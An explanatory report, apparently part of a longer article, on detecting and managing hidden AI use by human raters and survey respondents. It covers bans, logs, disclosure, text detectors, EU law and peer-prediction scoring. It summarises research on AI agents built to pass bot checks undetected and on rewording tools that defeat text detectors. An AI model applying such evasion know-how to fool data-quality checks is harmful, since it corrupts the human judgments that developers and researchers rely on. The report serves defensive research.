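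Cox also obtained an internal document for contractors who review other contractors' work. It forbids these reviewers to use AI, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation, for reviewing or writing feedback. Reviewers look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they are supposed to judge the overall pattern. They may not run AI-detection tools, which the document calls unreliable. They also may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier for contractors to hide it.

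The threat of dismissal deters raters only if they expect to be caught, and a click has no wording or punctuation to inspect for signs of AI use. Enforcement can be weak even for written work. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision in studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and the workers were paid for all 60.

Removing heavy users could be efficient where a company can identify them. In the same data, 21 of the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate of AI use would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%.

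A ban on AI doesn't make raters careful, though. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

Academic researchers take milder precautions. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI use among their crowdworkers, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions:

- 68% of the 31 warned workers about AI use.
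- 61% included attention checks.
- 32% disabled copying and pasting.
- 19% used CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep out software.

These figures describe common practice, but they can't show which precautions work. They cover only researchers who had seen AI use, so anyone whose precautions had prevented it completely is missing.

Few researchers wanted a total ban. Of the 120 whose views Velutharambath and colleagues classified, 11.7% said AI use by crowdworkers was never acceptable, 50.8% would allow it in limited cases such as correcting grammar, and 33.3% would allow it freely in some studies, mostly studies of AI use. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend strict limits for work that measures attitudes or personal experience, and those limits would cover moral ratings.

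### Barriers on the page

Disabling copy-paste takes a few lines of code. Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on Mechanical Turk, where their usual checks had flagged 83.7% of an earlier group. They estimated that at least 27.5% of the new group may still have used AI. They had to base this estimate on different signs, because blocking pasting had removed the best sign of AI use.

In 29.4% of responses, people gave replies such as "yes" to open questions or wrote something unrelated. The expected typing data was missing from 13.7% of responses, which suggests that some participants had disabled the survey's scripts. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy-paste enabled and recording its use, although they suspect that blocking it would work better on platforms with more conscientious workers.

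Barriers of this kind also work only on the device running the task. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports an online experiment that disabled text selection and copy-paste, but acknowledges that advice from a chatbot on a second device is much harder to detect or prevent.

Showing items as images is a weaker barrier than it used to be, because current chatbots can read images. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) still lists images and video among the useful measures, but mainly as obstacles to casual use. Images also exclude some blind raters, since screen readers generally need a text version, and supplying one would largely remove the barrier to AI use.

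Velutharambath and colleagues suggest having raters work only on phones, where copying text and switching between programs are more awkward. They cite no test of the idea and expect its advantage to shrink as phone makers build in AI assistants. The restriction also suits short items, such as thank-you notes, better than ten-page reports. Long reports are hard to compare on a phone, and a tired rater may be more inclined to ask an AI for help.

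### Software that completes the whole task

The barriers described so far are designed for a person who reads the item and then seeks help. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that software could complete surveys without a human respondent. Westwood's system gave each simulated respondent a demographic profile and a memory of its previous answers, which kept the answers consistent. The system passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. A pool of such respondents could look balanced by age, income and region even though one model produced every answer.

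Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the threat and treat different risks as one. One member of the Rothschild group works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but independent evidence partly supports their reply. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, chose five tests that AI agents often failed and people rarely failed. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 41% for a sample recruited through Mechanical Turk, and between those figures for five other suppliers. Some of those failures may come from people who looked up or pasted answers.

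Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know the tests. One designer's agent passed every test it attempted, but that designer knew all the tests and could practise on them. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

That cost would deter someone answering surveys for a dollar, but it protects an AI developer less, because a contractor who earns $35 an hour on a months-long project has more to gain from automation and more time to learn how the checks work. Agents have also become cheaper. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ready-made agents on a survey, including three that ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity.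 Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. The best check was written answers, which click-only rating doesn't collect.

A developer can use commercial filters to block automated visitors. Some agents get past these filters, which also don't stop a person from reading the item and consulting a chatbot separately.

Asking participants not to use AI can help even when they ignore the request, because an AI agent filling out the survey reads it too. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to fill out their survey. Claude's agent completed it in 17 of 30 attempts without the request and in none of 30 with it. For Perplexity's agent, completions fell from 21 to 7. Gemini's agent declined every time, with or without the request. This protection therefore depends on how the AI company trained its product.

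### Supervised and in-house work

Of these measures, only supervision deals with the second device. A developer can bring raters into an office or hold live video sessions in which they give their verdicts aloud. Rilla, Werner and colleagues consider live sessions the most reliable form of verification, but warn that they require far more staff and raise privacy concerns. Xu and Malkin mention cheaper alternatives, including the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams and, as a last resort, screen recording. Neither shows the rest of the room, where a rater could be using a second device.

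Supervision is worth its cost only if it prevents enough copying. Suppose a supervisor costs as much per hour as a rater and watches one person at a time. The budget for 100 unsupervised raters then pays for 50 supervised ones. If raters copy at random and their own errors are independent, the two pools are equally precise when the unsupervised raters copy on about 10% of items. The supervised pool is more precise only above that rate. If one supervisor can watch five people, the break-even rate falls to about 4.5%. Supervising everyone would therefore be worth the money at the rates in the 2023 trial, but not at the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues observed. The calculation ignores any consistent bias in the AI's answers, which supervision would also keep out.

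Supervision may also change moral judgments. A rater who thinks a lie told out of kindness is harmless may hesitate to say so aloud to an employer's representative. Letting raters enter their answers privately while the supervisor watches only for other devices would reduce that pressure. In-house raters also hear the company's views every day and may come to share them, in which case the company would replace AI as a common influence on their judgments.

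### Who leaves the pool, and who stays silent

Strict rules burden some raters more than others. A ban on AI translation and grammar tools barely affects a fluent English speaker, but it may exclude someone with clear moral views who struggles with a long English guideline. Blocking text selection can interfere with dictionaries and reading aids as well as chatbots. Losing these raters matters for independence because they may have had different upbringings and different reasons for their judgments.

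Screening for AI use can exclude many people. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, asked people on Prolific to judge whether Reddit posts expressed distress by choosing from fixed options. The instructions prohibited AI, the site blocked known browser agents, and the interface flagged anyone who selected and copied text. The screening stage flagged 38% of the people who began the study, and they could not continue. Sehgal and colleagues rarely saw AI use on the same platform, so many of these people had probably copied text for some other reason.

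Such a filter can distort a pool more than the copying it prevents. Suppose 55% of applicants prefer the thank-you note with the kind lie, but 65% of those the filter removes do, and it removes 38% of applicants. Only about 49% of the remaining raters prefer the lie, which reverses the majority. If the developer had kept everyone, and 1% of answers had come from an AI that always chose honesty, the share preferring the lie would have fallen from 55% by only about half a percentage point.

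When few answers involve AI, most of a check's accusations can be false. Suppose AI helped with 100 of 10,000 answers, and a check catches 90 of them but also flags 2.4% of the 9,900 honest ones, which is the share of people who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests when taking them in person. The check would wrongly flag about 238 answers, so nearly three quarters of its accusations would be false.

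Judging a rater's overall pattern, as OpenAI's reviewers are told to do, is much safer. Over 100 answers, an honest rater would collect two or three flags, while one who copied 30% of the time would collect about 29. This works only if false flags fall at random. A person whose careful, formal English resembles a chatbot's may be flagged repeatedly, and if reviewers keep their reasons secret, that person has no specific accusation to answer.

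Punishment also discourages honesty. In the 2023 trial, 31 workers left clear signs of AI use, such as fragments of ChatGPT's interface in their text, and only 11 of them admitted it. The full results in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* suggest that asking people not to use AI can stop more of them from admitting it than from doing it. Among workers who saw ordinary text, the direct request cut admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. However, among workers who couldn't copy and paste, admissions rose from 4.9% to 9.1%, so the pattern is not consistent.

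If a ban stops raters from admitting that they copied answers from AI, the developer can no longer use those admissions to set the copied answers aside. Under the simple copying model, a ban that halves copying but ends all disclosure leaves the pool about as informative as it would be if there were no ban and raters labeled half of their copied answers. A developer that expects most raters to be truthful may therefore learn more by allowing AI use and asking about it.

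### Pay, deadlines and training

Raters often work under conditions that make a quick second opinion from AI attractive. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. More than half of those given estimated completion times said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. And 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

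The findings there don't show how many of these workers used AI, but it's easy to see how the pressures on them could lead to it. A rater who has two minutes to judge a medical answer without medical training can guess, skip the task and lose the pay, or ask a chatbot. A ban rules out the chatbot but doesn't make the rater's guesses any more accurate.

Raising pay alone may not reduce AI use. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common in better-paid studies, even after they adjusted for length. Those studies may also be harder, which would explain the link even if higher pay doesn't itself increase AI use. However, two respondents to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey argued that fair pay and feasible deadlines reduce AI use.

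The evidence on task length is also mixed. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer submissions, although using a chatbot may have made some of them longer. When Xu and Malkin lengthened a survey from five to ten minutes at the same hourly rate, they flagged 2% of participants, compared with 8% in the shorter survey, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

How a company pays raters may matter more than how much it pays them. Raters paid per item earn more if a chatbot helps them finish faster. Those paid by the hour, with no target for speed, don't earn more by saving time, though a chatbot still spares them effort. For a moral question such as the thank-you note, a developer can also remove one reason to seek help by telling raters that there is no answer key and that they won't lose work for disagreeing with the majority. That promise is credible only if the developer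 stops dropping raters for low agreement.

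## Logging AI use, with disclosure and monitored tools

A ban on AI gives raters a reason to hide their use of it, and the developer then counts hidden AI answers as human judgments. A developer can instead tolerate some AI use and record where it happened. Raters can report it themselves, or the developer can build an AI tool into the rating page and record its use, log what raters do on the page, or run software that estimates whether AI wrote a rater's explanation.

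| Record | What it contains | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure question | The rater's own account of each item | Which tool the rater used, and for what | Anything the rater conceals |
| Built-in AI tool | Every query and reply | Whether the AI gave a verdict | AI use outside the tool |
| Behaviour log | Copying, pasting, leaving the page, typing, timing | That the rater may have sought help | A second device |
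| Text detector | A score for each written reason | That AI probably worded the reason | Reworded AI text, and copied verdicts that the rater explains in their own words |

### Asking raters

The easiest way to record AI use is to ask raters after each item whether they used AI and for what. Velutharambath and colleagues advise recording the tool, the kind of help and how heavily the worker relied on it. For preference labels, the kind of help matters most. A rater who asked a chatbot to explain an idiom in the thank-you note has still judged the note independently, while one who asked which draft was better may not have. Raters can also disclose AI use on a phone, which a log of the rating page cannot record.

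The 2023 trial showed that many raters who use AI don't admit it. But in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 31 of the 689 workers who had left no clear traces of AI use said they had used it, so asking workers identified some AI users whom the strictest checks missed.

Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI and told them that their answer wouldn't affect payment, but nobody on Prolific admitted using it. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of the first group said they had, though some of them may have been clicking at random.

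A promise of no penalty may work better for questions about past AI use. In the survey of Prolific workers that Zulkey described for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third admitted using AI at some point, after the researchers promised that this wouldn't affect eligibility for future studies. That question covered a worker's whole history, while Xu and Malkin's covered a single short survey, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, it's plausible that people admit a habit more readily than using AI on a task they've just done for the person paying them.

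A promise not to penalize raters for disclosing AI use is credible only if the developer pays the same for assisted ratings and keeps disclosures away from whoever assigns future work. If raters disclose AI use on 20% of items and the developer pays for those ratings but discards them, each remaining rating costs 25% more.

The question can also identify some AI agents. When Xu and Malkin had commercial browser agents fill out their survey, Perplexity's agent reported AI use in 27 of its 28 completed surveys and Claude's agent in 34 of 35. Someone intent on cheating could tell an agent to lie, so the question mainly detects casual use.

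### An AI tool inside the rating page

A developer can put an AI chat window next to the two drafts and store every query and reply, along with the time and the model version. This gives much more detail than a yes-or-no disclosure of AI use. The developer can see whether a rater asked for a fact, for arguments on both sides or for a verdict, and whether 30 raters received essentially the same reply.

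The tool will probably increase AI use, because it puts a chatbot in front of raters who would never have opened one themselves. Whether the increase is acceptable depends on how much hidden use the tool replaces. Suppose that under a ban, 100 raters, whose own errors are independent, secretly copy AI answers on a random 16% of items, about the rate that remained under the toughest conditions in the 2023 trial. The pool is then equivalent to about 28 independent raters. Now suppose a built-in tool raises copying to 40% of items, with 35% logged and 5% hidden. If the developer sets aside the logged copies, each item has 65 answers left, including 5 hidden copies, which are equivalent to answers from about 47 independent raters.

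The same tool reduces the number of independent ratings when hidden copying is already rare. At a hidden copying rate of 1%, the 100 raters are equivalent to about 99 independent ones without the tool. With it, setting aside 35 logged answers per item would leave at most 65.

The developer can reduce the loss by having the tool explain words and facts without picking a winner. Raters who want a verdict may then ask a chatbot on their phones. Some will use their phones whatever the tool does, because they prefer their usual chatbot or don't want an employer to read their questions. An empty log therefore doesn't prove that a rater made a judgment without AI.

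### Behaviour logs

Ordinary web pages can record when someone copies, pastes, switches tabs, types or clicks. Copying and pasting are the best-supported signs of AI use, but on their own they are also common among honest people. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of responses contained at least one copy or paste, so they flagged only repeated or combined copying and pasting.

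The first, smaller Prolific study in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* allows a rough check of copying as a sign of AI use, because its classifier used only the wording of the summaries. The classifier attributed 55% of summaries to AI where workers had copied text and 9% where they hadn't, and about 53% of workers used copy-paste. By those figures, copying would have flagged about 87% of the AI-written summaries and about 36% of the others.

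Other signs are weaker. Xu and Malkin found that frequent tab switching agreed with their main checks for 79.9% of participants, but a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 76.9%, because those checks flagged only 46 of 199 people. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same for suspected AI users as for other participants. Suspected AI users were slower, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI use, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign of it.

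All of these comparisons come from tasks with written answers. A rater who only clicks has nothing to paste, so the log can show at most that they copied the drafts or left the page. Raters can avoid the first sign by taking a screenshot, and both by using a phone. Raters also copy text to look up a word, and may leave the page to check a fact, as the guidelines require.

Prolific sells a packaged version of these logs. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, one check looks for AI help with free-text answers and another looks for automated software on all question types. Both analyse behaviour and ignore the wording of answers. They are on by default in AI Task Builder, a platform Prolific supports. Prolific advises against the first check for studies that have no free text, need only very short answers or require outside research, which rules out using it for most preference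 labels. The second check doesn't suit studies whose participants need accessibility tools.

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports Prolific's own tests of its two checks. The free-text check uses more than 15 behaviours, and 98.7% of its flags were correct, with false alarms on 0.6% of genuine answers. The software check made no errors on 125 people and 125 surveys completed by five AI agents, one of which Prolific had built to avoid detection. With only 125 people tested, the software check's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Those people also had the highest approval ratings on the platform, so they may have been unusually easy to tell apart from software. Outside researchers can't verify these results, as Westwood told Retraction Watch.

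### Detectors on written reasons

A developer can ask raters to explain some of their choices in a sentence or two and run a text detector on the explanations. Detectors have a reputation for unfairness, which early research justified. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors misclassified as AI-generated more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, reports median false-alarm rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native speakers, based on six experiments.

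Publicly available research detectors for AI text are still erratic. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT was released. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections by human editors raised one detector's rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and cut another's from 16.7% to 7.6%.

The best commercial detectors do much better. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and caught every unedited text from recent models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and their AI-written counterparts, and found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages.

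Raters' explanations are usually short. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written passages as AI and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre. Both detectors missed the most AI texts among news snippets, up to 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero, but there were apparently only nine snippets for each AI model. On short product reviews, which are closer to a rater's explanation, Pangram missed at most 1.5% of AI texts and GPTZero at most 13.4%.

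Detectors may also still be unfair to non-native writers on short texts. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI.

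A more basic problem is that detectors test how an explanation is worded, while the developer wants to know who made the judgment. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model polish published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the period. A rater who reached a view alone and then had a chatbot tidy up the English could likewise be flagged, while one who copied the chatbot's verdict and wrote the justification unaided would pass.

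Automated rewording also defeats detectors in some tests. Karr and colleagues put the AI-written abstracts through one commercial rewording tool, and both detectors then caught fewer than 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas used a different tool and found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Such results go out of date quickly because the makers of detectors and rewording tools respond to each other.

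### What a flag is worth

Suppose raters use AI on 20% of 1,000 ratings, and a check flags 80% of assisted ratings and 5% of unaided ones. It flags 160 of the 200 assisted ratings and 40 of the 800 unaided ones. One in five flagged ratings is therefore unaided, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%. The proportion of flags that are false grows as AI use becomes rarer.

Prolific's figure for correct flags also depends on how many of the test answers came from AI. If a check has a 0.6% false-alarm rate, 98.7% of its flags can be correct only if at least 31% of the test answers came from AI. If only 1% came from AI, more than a third of its flags would be wrong, even if it caught every AI answer.

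Flags too weak to justify dismissing a rater can still be good enough to correct an average. Suppose a developer applies the check from the first example to a pool of 100 raters who copy AI answers on a random 20% of items. If no ratings are dropped, the pool is equivalent to about 20 independent raters. If the developer drops every flagged rating, 80 remain on each item, of which 4 are copies, and the pool is equivalent to about 67. Losing 4 unaided ratings per item matters little, provided they don't come disproportionately from one group. A developer can therefore drop a rating because of a single flag but require much stronger evidence before acting against the rater.

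### From the log to the result

Suppose 100 raters judge the thank-you notes, and the log shows that 20 of them copied a chatbot's verdict in favour of the honest note. Of the other 80, 44 prefer the kind lie and 36 prefer the honest note. The honest note wins 56 to 44 if we count every rating equally, but the kind lie wins with 55% if we drop the assisted ratings.

Another option is to keep the 20 copied ratings but count them as a single vote, since they rest on one AI answer. The lie then gets 44 of 81 votes, or 54%. In reward model training, each of the 20 labels would have a weight of one twentieth. This method requires knowing which ratings rest on the same answer, which a built-in tool records but a log of tab switching doesn't. Ratings copied from three different chatbots shouldn't automatically count as three votes, because the chatbots share some mistakes.

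Dropping assisted ratings only when they match the AI's verdict introduces a new bias, even if the raters who disagreed with it thought for themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 raters consult an AI that favors honesty, none of them changes their mind, and 11 of the 20 prefer the lie. Removing the 9 who agreed with the AI leaves 55 votes for the lie and 36 for honesty, which raises the lie's share from a true 55% to 60%. It is safer to sort ratings by what the rater asked the AI for, regardless of what they chose afterwards.

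Dropping every assisted rating can also bias the pool, because AI users differ from other raters. In the 2023 trial, each additional year of age lowered the estimated chance of AI use by 0.18 percentage points, or about 7 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Suppose half the raters are young and use AI on 30% of items, while the older half use it on 10%. Dropping assisted ratings cuts the young share of the data from 50% to 44%. If 40% of young raters and 70% of older ones prefer the lie, overall preference for it rises from 55% to 57%.

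The developer can correct this by giving the remaining young raters more weight, but only if young people who use AI would have judged like those who don't, and they may not have. The people Xu and Malkin flagged were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces and less supportive of strict data rules. If those answers reflect real opinions, and not AI advice or careless clicking, removing them makes the public look more worried about technology than it is. Raters may also seek help mostly on items they find difficult, so removing the answers they got help with leaves those items to people who found them easy.

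Removing individual ratings does less damage than removing raters. Once the main task had begun, Aquilina and colleagues excluded only the ratings on which someone had copied text. After this and their other exclusions, only two of 1,200 posts had fewer than the required four ratings from each group.

Velutharambath and colleagues recommend comparing results before and after filtering. A developer can also calculate the lowest and highest possible results. If 44 of the 80 unaided raters preferred the lie, and nobody knows what the 20 assisted raters would have thought unaided, then the share of all 100 who would have preferred it without assistance is between 44% and 64%, so the majority is uncertain. If 56 of the 80 had preferred the lie, the range would be 56% to 76%, and it would have a majority whatever the other 20 would have thought.

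Current practice is cruder. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use, 56.8% excluded the answers, 27.3% kept them with a label and 25% analysed them separately, and some did more than one of these. Another 13.6% kept them without special treatment.

### Privacy and labour law

Typing logs, IP addresses and chatbot queries are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A developer with raters in the EU needs a legal basis for collecting them, has to tell the raters, and may keep only what the purpose requires. Methods based on IP addresses need particular care, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. A log can often record that someone pasted 80 words without storing the words. It is harder to keep private details out of a built-in chatbot's records, because a rater thinking about the thank-you note may type in a story about a real friend.

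The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, adds rules for companies that organise paid work by individuals at a client's request, partly or entirely online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The directive also covers companies based outside the EU if people do the work inside it. The rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

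A marketplace that distributes rating tasks to people in the EU seems to fit this definition. A staffing firm that supplies raters to AI developers also seems to fit if it monitors the raters automatically. A developer that hires raters directly for its own models may fall outside it, because it isn't providing a service to a client. Paid participation in academic surveys is less clear, since it may not count as work.

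Platforms covered by the directive have to tell workers what their automated systems monitor and how those systems affect decisions. They may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while people aren't working, or use personal data to infer political opinions or religious beliefs. The ban on these inferences matters for moral ratings, which can reveal a rater's politics and religion.

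A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Where these duties apply, secret grounds for removal, like those in the guidance for OpenAI's contractor reviewers, would be hard to reconcile with them.

Prolific's procedures meet some of these standards. According to the participants' version of Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, a first flag brings a warning, and a person reviews the evidence before Prolific puts an account on hold. Repeated flags can also lead to a temporary restriction, which support staff can't lift or shorten. If the directive applies and software imposes that restriction by itself, the restriction would break the rule that a human decides. This matters to honest workers because, at a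 false-alarm rate of 0.6%, someone who completes 100 checked studies has about a 45% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are random.

A directive binds governments, so raters can generally rely on these rules against a private company only once national law contains them. In a country that missed the deadline, the data protection regulation still protects raters by restricting fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person.

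## Finding copied AI answers in ratings that contain no text

Text detectors and page logs can both miss a rater who asks a chatbot on their phone and then clicks "A is better". The developer can't tell from one click where the answer came from, but can compare the pattern in a few hundred of the rater's answers with other people's answers and an AI model's answers to the same items.

The usual comparison, agreement with other raters, favours people who copy. Suppose 30 of 100 raters copy a chatbot that prefers the honest thank-you note to the one that tells a kind lie. Of the other 70, 38 prefer the lie and 32 prefer honesty. Each copier agrees with 61 of the 99 other raters, while each person who chose the lie agrees with only 37. A developer who drops raters for low agreement would keep every copier and lose the people who hold the most common view among those who didn't copy.

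### Scoring raters without an answer key

Peer prediction methods score raters when nobody knows the right answers. A rater's score depends on how much their answers reveal about other raters' answers. Two people who read the same comment carefully will often react to the same things in it, so their answers will be related even if they never communicate. Someone who clicks at random gives answers unrelated to anyone else's.

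Counting agreements doesn't measure this well. If 5% of comments are toxic, a rater who always clicks "not toxic" agrees with accurate colleagues 95% of the time without reading anything. A measure called correlated agreement corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which a rater's answers match a colleague's answers to different items. The rater who always clicks "not toxic" also matches 95% of those answers, so they score zero. An accurate rater matches accurate colleagues 100% of the time on the same items and 90.5% of the time on different ones, so they score 0.095.

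The correction fails when raters can all easily see something that has little to do with the question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade one another's essays and notice length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. If everyone grades by length, their grades vary from essay to essay and match one another closely, so everyone scores well. Gao and colleagues proved that if a scheme uses only the graders' reports and its designer doesn't know in advance how grades are distributed, it can't guarantee that the group is rewarded most for grading honestly. In several earlier experiments people reported honestly, but in one they coordinated on uninformative answers.

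Copying a chatbot's verdict is an even better shortcut than judging by essay length. It takes seconds, everyone who asks gets nearly the same answer, and that answer often matches a careful person's, so raters who copy it also score well when compared with careful raters.

### Comparing raters within groups of items

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to this problem. Their method uses the fact that the developer can ask the chatbot too:

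1. An AI model judges the items, or a sample of them. Its answers are the AI reference labels.
2. The developer sorts the items into groups by reference label, so that all the items on which the AI chose the honest note are together.
3. For each item a rater judged, the developer picks another rater who judged it and adds a point if the two agree.
4. The developer then subtracts a point if the rater's answer matches the other person's answer to a different item in the same group.
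5. The developer averages the points within each group, then averages the groups in proportion to their share of the items.

The result is

score = Σ (share of items in group) × (agreement on the same item − agreement across different items)

On a scale with more than two options, the developer first uses the data to determine which answers count as agreeing. Two answers agree if raters give them to the same item more often than expected by chance within the group, so "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" may count as a match.

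Consider four items on which the AI chose the honest note:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reference label | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Colleague | Honest | Lie | Honest | Honest |
| Careful rater | Honest | Lie | Honest | Lie |
| Copier | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest |

The careful rater and the copier each agree with the colleague on three of the four items, or 0.75. The score subtracts from this the rate at which a rater's answer matches the colleague's answer to a different item. Of the 12 such pairings, the copier matches in 9, which is also 0.75, and scores zero. The careful rater matches in 5, or 0.42, and scores 0.33. The careful rater scores higher because their answer follows the colleague's on item 2, where both departed from the AI, while the copier gives the same answer to every item in the group.

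The grouping is essential. The developer might add four items on which the AI chose the lie and every person's answers are the reverse of those in the table. If all eight items are in one group, the careful rater and the copier both score 0.29. If the new items are in a separate group, the careful rater still scores 0.33 and the copier still scores zero.

### What has to be true for the scores to work

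The copier in the example gave exactly the AI's reference labels. In practice, a chatbot may give different people different answers about the same item, and copied answers can then still be correlated within a group. Suppose that in the "honest" group, the chatbot would pick the honest note every time on half the items and half the time on the rest. Two people who query it separately would give the same answer on 75% of items, and their answers to different items would match 62.5% of the time. Each would score 0.125, the difference between those rates, without reading a draft.

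Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a strong and a weak set of assumptions. Under the strong set, a developer who already knows the reference label learns almost nothing more from a copied answer, either about the truth or about other copied answers. The method would then work, up to a small error, against any way of using AI. The weak set assumes that, within groups, two careful raters' answers are more closely related than two copied answers, or than a copied answer and a careful one. This is enough for the method to work only against simple strategies, in which a rater judges some items honestly and copies, guesses or repeats a favourite answer on the rest.

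Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on two sets of real ratings. In the first, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the second, people on Prolific compared two AI answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale. This second set has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Five language models also answered every question three times, and their answers were used as both reference labels and copied answers.

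The strong assumptions failed, even when the copied answer and the reference label came from the same model. Knowing the label weakened the link between copied and human answers but didn't remove it. The weak assumption held almost everywhere when the developer used the same model as the copiers, though sometimes by a small margin. On the toxicity question, relatedness within groups was 0.167 between two people's answers and 0.161 between two GPT-3.5 answers.

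In the one exception, two GPT-4 answers were more closely related (0.256) than two people's answers (0.225). In a pool where nearly everyone copied GPT-4, the copiers would therefore outscore the few careful raters. This matters for AI developers because the exception came from the preference data and GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models.

### How well the scores find cheats

Nobody knows which raters in these datasets used AI, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Some copied an AI on every item, some clicked at random, and some gave the most common answer 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the pool.

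The measure of success is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen original rater gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cheat. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

When the copiers used GPT-4, the new method scored 0.85 on the preference data, and the four alternatives scored between 0.65 and 0.70. In the worst tenth of trials, the new method scored 0.77 or below and the alternatives scored 0.45 or below, so under the alternatives the copiers usually outscored the real raters in those trials. On the comments, the new method scored 0.85 for hatefulness, 0.94 for offensiveness and 0.91 for toxicity. But correlated agreement without any AI labels scored only 0.01 to 0.02 lower on those three questions, so the reference labels added little there.

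The advantage on preference data also depends on which model the cheats copied:

| Model copied | Plain agreement | Agreement against the AI | Correlated agreement | Error-rate model | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
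| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

"Agreement against the AI" counts only the agreements in which both raters differ from the reference label. The 1979 error-rate model alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating how often each rater gets them wrong. It did as well as the new method or better for every AI model except GPT-4, probably because the weaker models judged so differently from people that anyone copying them stood out. GPT-4's judgments were closer to human ones, and today's models are probably more like GPT-4 in this respect than like the others.

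The AUC figures cover all three kinds of cheat together. On average, only about a third of the cheats were AI copiers, so 0.85 does not measure how well the method finds AI copiers in particular.

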